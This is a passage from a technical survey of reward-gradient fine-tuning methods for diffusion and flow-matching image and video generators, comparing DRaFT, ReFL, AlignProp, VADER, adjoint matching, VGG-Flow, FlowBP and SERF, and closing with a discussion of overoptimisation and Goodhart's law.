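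### Four methods in one algorithm

The simplest solution is to stop the backward pass early. Four methods from 2023 share the same training loop and differ mainly in where they stop:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise.
2. Denoise without storing activations until the chosen stopping point.
3. Store activations from there on, and have the judge score the result.
4. Pass the gradient back to the stopping point and update the weights.

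| Method | Denoising steps in the backward pass | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | The finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last $K$ | The finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with new noise | The finished image and re-denoised copies |
| ReFL | One, chosen at random near the end | An estimate of the finished image |

ReFL, or reward feedback learning, is the oldest of the four and comes from *ImageReward*. It doesn't run the chain to the end. At the chosen step, it removes all of the predicted noise at once:

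$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The judge scores the decoded estimate, and the gradient passes back through this single use of the network.

Early estimates of the final image are too blurry to judge. In tests with a 40-step chain, every estimate scored badly during the first 15 steps. Good images began to stand out after that, and the scores generally separated good from bad after 30 steps. ReFL therefore scores the estimate from a random step among the last ten. It also trains on ordinary captioned images with the original pretraining loss, to slow overfitting.

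On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred ReFL's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. Against the same baseline, the win rate was 55.2% for filtering the training data by reward and 39.5% for weighting the training images by reward. For fine-tuning on the generator's own best-scoring images, the win rate fell to 21.0% after three rounds. These other methods had done better in their own developers' tests, which used narrower sets of prompts.

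DRaFT-K scores the finished image rather than a blurry estimate of it. With $K=1$ it needs neither checkpointing nor much extra memory. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes several gradients from each image. It adds noise to the finished latent, as much as was there before the last step, then denoises it again and backpropagates the gradient of the new score. Two such copies give three gradients to combine for each image. The copies add only about 10% to the computation because generating the image already takes 50 steps. Training becomes about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1.

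The researchers also tried computing the judge's gradient once and reusing it for the noisy copies, but training became unstable, probably because the gradient can change a lot between two images that look almost the same.

### DRaFT's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) tests DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. The simplest experiment used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the judge. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO and, in its low-variance form, about twice as fast as ReFL. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 out of 10, so at 200 times the speed DRaFT would need about 250.

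All the methods produced better images at first, but later produced nearly identical high-scoring ones. Two attempts to prevent this failed. Randomly switching off parts of the judge during training still led to uniform images, even when 95% was off. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch increased variety but lowered aesthetic scores and exaggerated the style. Shrinking the adapter after training limited overfitting to the judge more effectively than stopping early or penalising drift.

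A larger experiment used HPSv2 as the judge. Its 10,000 updates, each on 16 images, took about eight hours on 16 Google TPU chips. The table shows average HPSv2 scores on test prompts.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last step | 0.347 |
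| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

The scores fall sharply when the backward pass covers more than ten steps. But high scores here don't mean equally good images. The best untuned generator in the comparison scored 0.279, and SDXL 0.9, a newer and larger Stable Diffusion model, scored only 0.277. A few hours of fine-tuning probably didn't make the older model so much better than SDXL 0.9. The older, fine-tuned model was the only one trained directly on this judge.

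DRaFT-LV's gains carried over well to new prompts but much less well to a different judge. When the researchers trained it on Pick-a-Pic's prompts, it scored 0.335 on the HPSv2 test prompts, achieving 78% of the full gain. When they trained it with PickScore as the judge, its HPSv2 score reached only 0.287, or 21% of the gain. The researchers describe this as transferring fairly well, but about four-fifths of the HPSv2 gain depended on training with HPSv2 as the judge.

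For a larger run, the researchers combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The resulting generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time. But the tuned generator sometimes added fine detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

### How much of the chain to train

Training only the last step can work because every step uses the same adapter, so a change learned at the end affects the whole chain. The last step alone couldn't add a missing object to the picture. In a test of DRaFT that switched on the adapter for only part of the sampling, the images changed little unless it was active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps, and using it early in the chain mattered too.

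Other groups have found that training on only the last step works less well. *ImageReward* reports that it was very unstable and gave bad results, which is why ReFL picks its step at random. When AlignProp backpropagated through all 50 steps, training collapsed within two epochs, so Prabhudesai and colleagues chose a new random number of steps, from 0 to 50, for each update. After 100 epochs, this gave an HPSv2 score of 3.30 (apparently on a scale multiplied by ten), compared with 3.14 for always using the last ten steps and 2.91 for using only the last step.

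These experiments differed in learning rate, length of training and regularisation, and none of the papers isolates the cause. The results agree that training through the entire chain is a poor choice, but they don't establish whether the best alternative is one step, a few steps or a random number of steps.

AlignProp's other results were good, though early. On the same four GPUs, it reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, compared with about 23 hours for DDPO, which the researchers call a 25-fold speed-up. But the original generator already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so the target was only a small improvement. In a test with 500 responses per question, people preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's 71% of the time for quality and 65% of the time for matching the prompt. The researchers withdrew the paper in late 2024, noting that their later work on video subsumes it.

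### Video

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) presents VADER, a method for fine-tuning video generators. The gradient's advantage over a single score should be larger for video than for images. Doubling a video's width and height gives the gradient four times as many entries, while a score-based method still gets one number for the whole video. In the paper's experiments, the gap between VADER and the score-based method DDPO after 100 updates grew with resolution.

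Video also takes more memory, because the computer has to store every frame. VADER combines adapters and checkpointing with three further savings:

- The backward pass covers only one denoising step. The group found this competitive for video, although it had been the worst choice in their experiments with images.
- The decoder turns only a random selection of frames into pixels, and the judge scores only those.
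- For longer videos, the computer moves stored results from the GPU to ordinary memory.

The code can train on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. The researchers used two GPUs with 48 gigabytes each, and a typical run took 12 hours.

VADER raised the average aesthetic score of text-to-video outputs from 4.61 to 7.31. DDPO reached 4.63, and a version of DPO that used the reward model to choose the preferred videos reached 4.71. VADER scored 7.12 on new prompts, so its improvement extended beyond the training prompts. These results show that DDPO and DPO improved slowly within the available computing time, but not how well they would do with longer training.

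Most of the judges were image models that scored each frame separately. This doesn't reward motion, so a generator could in principle score well with a still picture. The researchers say they didn't see this happen, and suggest that pretraining kept the videos moving. They also used judges that take several frames at once. One of these, V-JEPA, measures how well a network predicts hidden parts of a video from the rest. Training on it helped an image-to-video generator keep objects intact in clips three times the usual length.

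In a human evaluation with 100 responses per question, people preferred VADER's videos to those of ModelScope, the original generator, 79% of the time for quality and 61% of the time for agreement with the prompt. These are clear improvements, but the study was small and compared VADER only with ModelScope.

A detailed gradient doesn't always help. In McAllister and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the version that passed the judge's gradient back through the sampler matched prompts worst. Gradients raise the judge's score quickly, but people may not like the images any better.

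### Gradient shortcuts

Stopping early leaves the steps before the stopping point without direct training. Wu, Hao and colleagues found in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) that training these earlier steps was crucial for rewards based on low-level features of the image. Their method, DRTune, reaches them by blocking the gradient at the input of the denoising network. Each new latent is a weighted sum of the old latent and the network's output, so the gradient can still travel back through the old latent without passing through one network after another.

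Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, derived a similar shortcut from research on parallel sampling. The finished latent equals the starting noise minus the sum of all the changes made along the way:

$$x_0=x_T-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_\theta(x_t,t),$$

where $u_\theta$ is the velocity computed from the network's prediction. If one ignores the fact that each $x_t$ also depends on the weights, the derivative is a simple sum with one term per step. In the full formula for the gradient, this amounts to replacing the whole product with 1. When each step multiplies changes by 1.1, the full gradient gives the first step 107 times the weight of the last, whereas the shortcut weights them equally.

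Storing activations for every step would still take a lot of memory, so the method picks one step at random for each update. It runs the sampler as usual, stores activations only at that step and passes the judge's gradient directly to it. Over many updates, training covers every step.

The paper also limits how wrong the shortcut can be. If $\rho$ is the largest possible size of the judge's gradient and $L$ limits the direct effect of the weights on the chain, the error is at most

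$$\frac{\lambda\rho L}{1-\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$, which must be below 1, measures how strongly the latents in the chain depend on one another. The error is at most $0.11\rho L$ if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but it can be as large as $\rho L$ if $\lambda$ is 0.5. Since $\rho L$ is also the maximum size of the shortcut gradient, the guarantee is then of little use. Dou and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ is small because parallel samplers need only a few rounds to converge. But a small $\lambda$ would also keep the full gradient from growing much beyond $\rho L$. That is hard to reconcile with the exploding gradients they measured, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

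With a latent diffusion model, computing a gradient took 1.9 seconds and 10.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17.1 seconds and 15.9 gigabytes for AdjointDPM, the faster of two full-backpropagation methods. That is a saving of about 90% in time and 35% in memory. These figures are for adjusting the starting noise of one image while keeping the generator's weights fixed.

Fine-tuning the weights with the shortcut took about half as long as with AlignProp using a random number of steps, roughly as expected from the compute each requires. Sampling takes 50 forward passes, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. AlignProp reruns and backpropagates through 25 steps on average, which adds the equivalent of 75 forward passes, for a total of 125. The shortcut backpropagates through only one step, for a total of 52. DRaFT-1 also totals 52 by this estimate, so the shortcut's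 advantage over it must come from better training rather than faster updates.

Dou and colleagues did find that the shortcut improved training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 45 animals for 1,000 updates, with the aesthetic predictor or HPSv2 as the judge. The version trained only on the last step eventually became unstable, and the shortcut improved faster than AlignProp even with the same number of updates. They used much weaker weight decay than DRaFT did, which may matter because weight decay pulls the adapter toward zero and so toward the original generator. The shortcut didn't prevent reward hacking either, and with the aesthetic predictor the images again lost their variety.

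Instead of fine-tuning the generator, a developer can leave it unchanged and use the judge's gradient to improve each image by adjusting its starting noise. DOODL, an early method of this kind, made generation about 60 times slower in DRaFT's tests, which used 20 rounds of optimisation per image. Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, during training. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) nevertheless argues that fine-tuning is too computationally demanding and inflexible, and lists several newer methods that adjust the noise or the representation of the prompt for each image. Which approach uses less computation depends on how many images people will generate before the developer wants to change the judge.

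### Missing gradients and the problem of text

All these methods need every step between the weights and the score to be differentiable. Developers can sometimes replace a step that isn't. The size of a JPEG file, for instance, isn't differentiable, so DRaFT uses a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewards images that change little when compressed. This led to simple pictures with plain backgrounds. DRaFT also replaces the number of objects a detector finds with the detector's confidence in each one, which is differentiable. Training on that confidence put more strawberries in bowls of fruit and removed people from pictures of a farmers' market.

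For text, the step that blocks the gradient is the choice of a token, and it is much harder to replace. A reward model for text does have a gradient, because it converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its score varies smoothly with those numbers. The writer Gwern Branwen proposed using this gradient in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, after experiments that ended in January 2020.

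Branwen had trained GPT-2 to write music in a text notation, using PPO and a reward model fitted to about 7,400 of his own ratings. In blind comparisons, he preferred the fine-tuned model's music only 93 times out of 210. Each run took days and usually ended with the generator repeating a single sequence that the reward model wrongly scored highly. He could rate that sequence as bad and retrain the reward model, but the next run would end with another such sequence.

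He suggested dropping the generator and improving the music directly:

1. Start with random sequences and convert them to embeddings.
2. Keep the reward model fixed and change the embeddings by gradient ascent to raise the score.
3. Have a person rate the results, and retrain the reward model on the new ratings.
4. If a fast generator is needed, train one to imitate the improved sequences.

One attraction was that many sequences could improve in parallel from different starting points. They would probably expose several of the reward model's flaws at once, whereas each PPO run exposed only one.

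The main difficulty is turning the improved embeddings back into text. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings 0 and 1, and the reward model's score peaks at 0.5. Gradient ascent ends at 0.5, which isn't a token, and rounding to either token loses the gain. The reward model also wasn't trained on such in-between values, so its high score there may be meaningless. Branwen noted that similar attempts with the language models BERT and T5 had run into this problem.

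One partial solution is PPLM, a method from Uber that follows the gradients of GPT-2 and a second network together, so that the text remains plausible while it moves toward a goal such as sounding positive. Another is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which picks a real token in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted blend of all the tokens. This makes a gradient available, but it is the gradient for the blend and may point the wrong way for the token the reader sees. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reports that the estimator seemed to work in a small experiment in 2023.

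## Gradient methods that keep the model close to its original distribution

Plain reward backpropagation, as in ReFL and DRaFT, maximises only the judge's average score. If one picture of a raccoon scores slightly higher than every other, the optimal generator produces that picture for every raccoon request. Early stopping and small adapters keep real generators from collapsing this far, but training still pushes them in that direction.

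Fine-tuning on a reward model can quickly reduce the variety of a model's images. In *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with ReFL for 400 updates. The average score from the LAION aesthetic predictor rose from 5.99 to 10.00, while the variety within a batch of images fell by about three-quarters, from 23.1 to 5.6. They measured variety as the variance of image features from DreamSim, a network that rates visual similarity.

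Most of the methods below aim instead at the target that a KL penalty gives text generators, the reference distribution reweighted by reward:

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Under this target, an image that the original generator almost never makes stays rare unless it scores much higher than the alternatives. Adding the KL penalty to the reward is enough to make this target the optimum for a language model, but usually not for a diffusion or flow matching model, because of the starting noise.

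### Fine-tuning as a control problem

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat sampling like steering a boat that already drifts with a current. The reference model supplies the drift. Fine-tuning adds a push $u$ at each step, and the aim is to reach a high-scoring image with as little pushing as possible:

$$\max_u\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1\lVert u(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt\right].$$

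As before, $x_0$ is the finished image and $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0. The push is measured relative to the noise the sampler adds at the same step. Moving the image a given distance therefore incurs a smaller penalty at a noisy step, because the reference model might have made the same move by chance. On average, the total penalty for the pushes equals the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and reference sampling chains, provided both begin from the same starting noise.

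That last condition is a problem because fine-tuning changes the steps but not the starting noise, which always comes from the same Gaussian distribution. The ideal solution can therefore reweight only the images that each starting noise can lead to.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting noise and two possible images. The first kind leads to image A 90% of the time and the second leads to image B 90% of the time, so the reference model makes each image half the time. If B's reward gives it three times the weight of A, the target distribution contains 75% B. But reweighting each kind of noise separately gives 25% B from the first and 96% from the second, for an average of 61%. If the starting noise fully determined the image, as it does in an ordinary flow matching sampler, the share of B would stay at 50%.

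The bias disappears if the sampler adds so much fresh noise along the way that the finished image no longer depends on where it started. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For the usual flow matching model, their noise schedule is

$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{2t}{1-t}.$$

This is infinite at pure noise, 2 halfway through and zero at the finished image. The resulting sampler is the one from Flow-GRPO with a particular choice of $\sigma_t$. Other schedules can also erase the starting noise, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that with this one, a developer can turn off the added noise after training and the fine-tuned model still produces the target distribution with its normal sampler. An earlier, more complicated remedy was to train a second model to choose the starting noise.

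### The regression loss in adjoint matching

The best push at a noisy image depends on every step that follows. Adjoint matching estimates it by carrying the judge's gradient backwards along the chain, then trains the network to reproduce the result:

1. Generate images with the memoryless sampler, without storing activations.
2. Compute the reward gradient at each finished image and divide it by $\beta$. Call this $g_0$.
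3. Carry the gradient back from the finished image to the starting noise, one small step of size $h$ at a time:

$$g_{t+h}=g_t-h\left[\nabla_x\left(2v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)+\frac{x_t}{1-t}\right)\right]^{\top}g_t.$$

4. Train the velocity at every step of the chain to minimise

$$\left\lVert\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\bigl(v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\bigr)+\sigma_t\,g_t\right\rVert^2.$$

The loss is lowest when $v_\theta=v_{\text{ref}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,g_t$. The minus sign appears because the velocity points toward noise, and the sampler follows it in reverse.

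The third step leaves out the terms of the full derivative that describe how a change in $x_t$ alters the pushes at all later steps. The method drops these terms because they average to zero at the ideal solution. Without them, it needs only the reference model's derivatives, and each step becomes an ordinary regression problem that doesn't require the activations of the whole chain. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that $g_t$ is therefore not the true gradient in general, although dropping the terms doesn't change the ideal solution. The paper also derives a loss for other noise schedules, which don't automatically cancel the bias from the starting noise.

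The theory shows that the regression has only one solution, which gives the reweighted distribution. It assumes a perfectly pretrained reference model and doesn't cover how close a few hundred updates will get to that solution.

### Value gradients and GFlowNets

Adjoint matching requires a backward pass through the reference model at every sampling step. VGG-Flow (Liu, Xiao and colleagues) avoids this by training a second network to predict the best change in velocity directly. It keeps the ordinary sampler, which adds no noise, and replaces the KL penalty with a constant $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' velocities. Under this objective, the best change in velocity is proportional to the gradient of a value function, which measures the best achievable balance of reward and penalty from any noisy image.

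To predict that gradient, VGG-Flow starts with the judge's gradient at a one-step estimate of the finished image, and the second network learns a correction. Training makes the predictions at neighbouring times consistent and makes the prediction at the end of the chain match the judge's gradient.

VGG-Flow's target only approximates the reweighted distribution. Liu, Xiao and colleagues state that the two are close only when $\lambda$ is fairly small, meaning the penalty is weak. In their experiments, VGG-Flow still preserved variety well. With the aesthetic predictor as the judge, it reached a score of 8.24 and kept variety at 22.1, close to the original 23.1. Adjoint matching kept about the same variety but reached a score of only 6.87. With HPSv2 as the judge, VGG-Flow and ReFL reached practically the same score, but variety fell from 22.4 to 18.4 with VGG-Flow and to 14.1 with ReFL.

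Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, offer another way to reach the reweighted distribution. They train a step-by-step generator to produce each output with probability proportional to a chosen quantity, here $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A gradient-informed version from 2025 uses detailed balance, which requires the probability flow from one noisy image to the next to equal the flow back. The method matches the gradients of the two sides, which lets it use the judge's gradient. But the judge can score only finished images, so the method must approximate the gradient at noisy ones. The method also needs random sampling steps, so Liu, Xiao and colleagues regard it as unsuitable for flow matching models with their usual deterministic sampler.

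### Trading quality for variety

A developer can also use the reward-trained model only for the later denoising steps, which add detail. The early steps matter most for variety because they largely determine an image's composition and the pose of any people in it. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts sampling with the original model and then switches to the reward-trained one. Switching later gives more variety but lower quality.

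A model trained with ordinary ReFL needs at least half of the denoising steps to improve an image much, probably because it has learned to make its changes early. ImageReFL trains the model to work in fewer steps. It adds noise to a real image, has the model denoise it and uses the judge's gradient to raise the score of the result. To limit overfitting, it adds the normal pretraining loss and makes every fourth update a standard ReFL update.

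Sorokin and colleagues measured variety in several ways:

- DinoDiversity is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, using features from DINO, a general-purpose vision network.
- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and spread of image features in two collections, here generated images and 10,000 real photographs. Lower is closer.
- Two covariance distances compare only the spread of the features.

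The first measure detects a generator that keeps making the same image for a given prompt. FID can fail to detect this, because such a generator still makes many different images across thousands of prompts. FID also rises when images become more stylised, whether or not they become more alike.

The table shows results for SDXL with HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, as the judge. All versions use 40 steps.

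| Version | HPSv2.1 (×100) | PickScore | DinoDiversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL for all steps | 39.31 | 22.96 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| Original for 20 steps, then ReFL | 37.02 | 23.25 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| Original for 35 steps, then ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 0.212 | 31.7 |

Ordinary ReFL scores highest on HPSv2.1, the judge used to train it, and lowest on PickScore, which suggests overfitting. Most of the recovered variety comes from switching models, which needs no new training. ImageReFL adds some quality but loses some of the variety.

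In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, people mostly preferred ImageReFL to ReFL. Its win rate for variety was between 69% and 77% in four combinations of generator and judge. For attractiveness, it was 69% to 73% in three combinations, but only 46% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with HPSv2.1. ImageReFL also requires two sets of weights at generation time, which is a burden for large models.

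High variety isn't always desirable. Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, 2026) trained generators to make images that change little under JPEG compression. Of the five methods they tested, adjoint matching produced the most varied images (0.194, against 0.101 to 0.150 for the others) but had by far the lowest ImageReward score. A variety score is therefore most informative alongside a quality score from a judge that wasn't used in training.

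### Four choices in reward backpropagation

While some groups changed the objective, others kept maximising reward alone and looked for better gradients. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, a study from June, describe the existing methods as combinations of four choices:

- **Input to the judge.** The judge can score the finished image or a one-step estimate of it.
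- **Active steps.** Only some steps store activations and pass gradients to the weights.
- **Weights.** Each active step's contribution can count in proportion to its length, or the method can use a more accurate rule for integrating velocity over a long interval.
- **Coupling.** The gradient from later steps can pass through the network to earlier ones, in full, in part or not at all.

Their framework, FlowBP, first runs the whole sampler without storing activations, then reruns a few chosen steps with gradients switched on. It substitutes these into the saved chain, so the judge can score the actual finished image. With no coupling, the derivative of that image is a simple sum over the set $A$ of active steps:

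$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=-\sum_{i\in A}h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $h_i$ is the length of step $i$. This is close to the one-step shortcut of Dou and colleagues, but with three or four steps per update. Coupling adds a term with a single extra derivative through the network, so the gradient can't grow exponentially along the chain.

The framework produced three new methods. FlowBP-Sparse uses no coupling. FlowBP-Bridge splits the chain in two and lets an adjustable part of the gradient cross the split. FlowBP-Lagrange improves on LeapAlign, an earlier 2026 method that covers most of the chain in two long jumps. LeapAlign's reward sometimes collapsed when its jumps landed far from the true image. FlowBP-Lagrange fits a curve through several velocities in each jump, which makes the landing point more accurate.

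The sparse version samples late steps much more often than early ones. For two of the three generators, any one draw has a 78% chance of coming from the last ten of 25 steps and a 7% chance of coming from the first ten.

Wang and colleagues trained three generators with HPSv2.1 for 250 or 300 updates, on 8 or 16 GPUs, and tested them on 400 new prompts. The table shows the HPSv2.1 scores.

| Version | SD3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev (12 billion parameters) | FLUX.2-Klein-base (9 billion) |
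|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.287 |
| ReFL | 0.387 | 0.393 | 0.427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.382 | 0.390 | 0.423 |
| LeapAlign | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.438 |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.397 | 0.412 | 0.439 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.400 | 0.413 | 0.432 |

The new methods also did best on nearly all the judges that weren't used in training. But the best older method achieved 92% to 94% of the best new method's gain on each generator. The default setup used one random seed, so small differences between the three variants may be noise.

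Scoring the finished image instead of a one-step estimate, with no other change, raised ReFL's HPSv2.1 score on FLUX.1-dev from 0.393 to 0.399 and improved all four other measures. The same change improved DRTune's results on every measure. A moderate amount of coupling worked better than very little or a lot.

FlowBP-Lagrange raised FLUX.1-dev's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, from 63.3% to 69.9%. About half of that gain came from giving each object its correct colour, where the score rose from 40% to 60%. Counting improved by less than 2 points.

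Wang and colleagues didn't measure variety, and nothing in their objective preserves it. Training stops rewarding an image once its score passes 0.55, but average scores never got above 0.44, so this limit probably had little effect.

### Reusing the finished image's gradient

Passaro and colleagues' method, called SERF, simplifies adjoint matching until almost nothing has to travel back through the chain:

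1. Generate a finished image with the ordinary sampler, using as few as five steps.
2. Compute the reward gradient at that image once.
3. Add fresh noise to the image, in four different random amounts.
4. At each noisy copy, train the velocity toward the original model's velocity, shifted by the reward gradient.

In the notation used above, and with $k$ for the strength of the reward, the loss is

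$$\bigl\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)+k\,\nabla r(x_0)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Adjoint matching transforms the gradient at every step as it carries it back to $x_t$. SERF uses the finished image's gradient unchanged, which assumes that a small change to the noisy image would change the finished one by the same amount in the same direction. This assumption is nearly true close to the end of sampling but unreliable near the start, so SERF uses low noise levels more often.

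Passaro and colleagues checked this approximation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With about 15% noise remaining, the cosine between a single unchanged gradient and an estimate of the correct one was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Averaging the gradients over many possible endings from the same noisy image raised the cosine to about 0.3. Regression averages in this way over many updates, which helps explain why such a rough signal is useful. The approximation gives up adjoint matching's guarantee, so SERF provably reaches a reweighted distribution only in simple cases, such as a linear reward with evenly spread Gaussian data.

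The researchers compared five gradient methods on this generator, using 300 updates of 64 images each on four GPUs. The table shows results with HPSv2.1 as the judge, at checkpoints chosen for scores near 0.365. RSM, another 2026 method, resembles SERF but applies the gradient to noisy images from the original sampling run. FID here measures drift by comparing each generator's images with the original model's for the same prompt.

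| Method | GPU-hours for 300 updates | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | FID | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.294 | 22.36 | 1.01 | – | 0.121 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.9 | 0.365 | 22.70 | 1.21 | 193 | 0.071 |
| VGG-Flow | 42.4 | 0.365 | 22.86 | 1.20 | 160 | 0.097 |
| Adjoint matching | 24.4 | 0.338 | 22.59 | 1.28 | 189 | 0.074 |
| RSM | 3.0 | 0.365 | 22.88 | 1.23 | 148 | 0.099 |
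| SERF | 3.0 | 0.364 | 23.12 | 1.32 | 127 | 0.092 |

The GPU-hours are calculated from the measured time per update. SERF needed about a thirteenth of adjoint matching's training time and about a sixteenth of VGG-Flow's to reach the same HPSv2.1 score. It also scored highest on the two judges not used in training. Its lead over RSM must come largely from the fresh noise, because a separate test that changed only the noise found a substantial benefit.

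SERF still lost about a quarter of the original variety, slightly more than RSM and VGG-Flow. Classifier-free guidance, which all of these versions use, had already halved the variety from 0.241 before any fine-tuning.

Adjoint matching has the strongest guarantee of closeness to the reference distribution, yet here it lost almost as much variety as DRaFT-LV. The strength of the reward may explain this. The researchers multiplied the HPSv2.1 score by 1,000,000 for adjoint matching, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 0.000001. If the number means the same in their code as in the theory, an image that scores just 0.0001 higher becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely relative to the reference model. The ideal distribution is then nearly as narrow as if the reward alone were maximised, and the model keeps some variety mainly because training stops early.

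Passaro and colleagues chose a judge score of 0.365 as a level with large gains but no pronounced reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' methods raised the same generator's score to about 0.400. The two setups differ in several ways, but at the higher scores, further gains may no longer mean better images. Neither comparison used human raters, so this remains uncertain.

### Gradients against scores on current generators

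The experiments with VGG-Flow, FlowBP and SERF compare gradient methods only with one another. They show that these methods have become less computationally demanding and better at preserving quality, but they do not show whether a developer with access to the judge's gradient should use them instead of training on scores.

McAllister and colleagues' finite-difference experiments offer more direct evidence, because their method worked about as well with scores alone as with the judge's true gradient. Like SERF, it takes one direction from the finished image and applies it to every step. Both versions beat passing the gradient back through the sampler, so how an update reaches the earlier steps may matter more than whether it uses a derivative. However, the experiments compare versions after the same number of epochs, and the computing time for those epochs can differ between versions.

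The older evidence for gradients is also out of date. DRaFT had a 200-fold advantage over DDPO in 2023, but score-only methods have since become much faster. Passaro and colleagues cite a 2026 method, reinforce adjoint matching, that reached the same reward as Flow-GRPO in up to 50 times fewer training steps.

Counting steps or updates can be misleading too, since one VGG-Flow update takes 14 times as long as one SERF update. A fair test would compare SERF with a recent score-only method, such as DiffusionNFT or the finite-difference method, on human ratings and variety, giving both the same generator, judge, GPU-hours and tuning effort. Results on a model the size of FLUX.1-dev would be especially useful, because Wang and colleagues tested only gradient methods there.

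A developer who mainly needs correct counts and positions can optimise for them directly only by training on scores such as GenEval's, which have no usable gradient. The better methods of gradient training on preference judges raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to between 67% and 71% on a GenEval subset. Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, which trained on GenEval's own scores, reached 94% to 98%. The gap overstates the difference in general ability, because the training prompts for Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT closely resembled the test.

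## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and gradient training can all lead to overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised generator can earn high proxy rewards on new prompts too, because it has learned what the judge rewards, which isn't quite what people want.

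### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than RLHF. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

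- Regressional: the proxy is quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks quality among ordinary outputs but not among extreme ones. A judge trained on short answers might learn that longer is better, which stops being true after a page or two.
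- Causal: the proxy and quality go together only because something else affects both. Well-informed answers tend to be long, but padding a poor answer doesn't make it better informed.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims manipulates the measure. In colonial India, the story goes, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

### Why noise alone can't make quality fall

The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Let $X$ be an output's true quality and $Z$ the judge's error, so that the proxy reward is $S=X+Z$. Suppose that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. They then play identical roles in the sum, so on average each must contribute half of it:

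$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=s]=\frac{s}{2}.$$

When true quality $X$ and noise $Z$ have equal variance, half of any gain from selection is noise. More generally, quality's share of the gain is $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, as Gao and colleagues prove in their study of overoptimisation.

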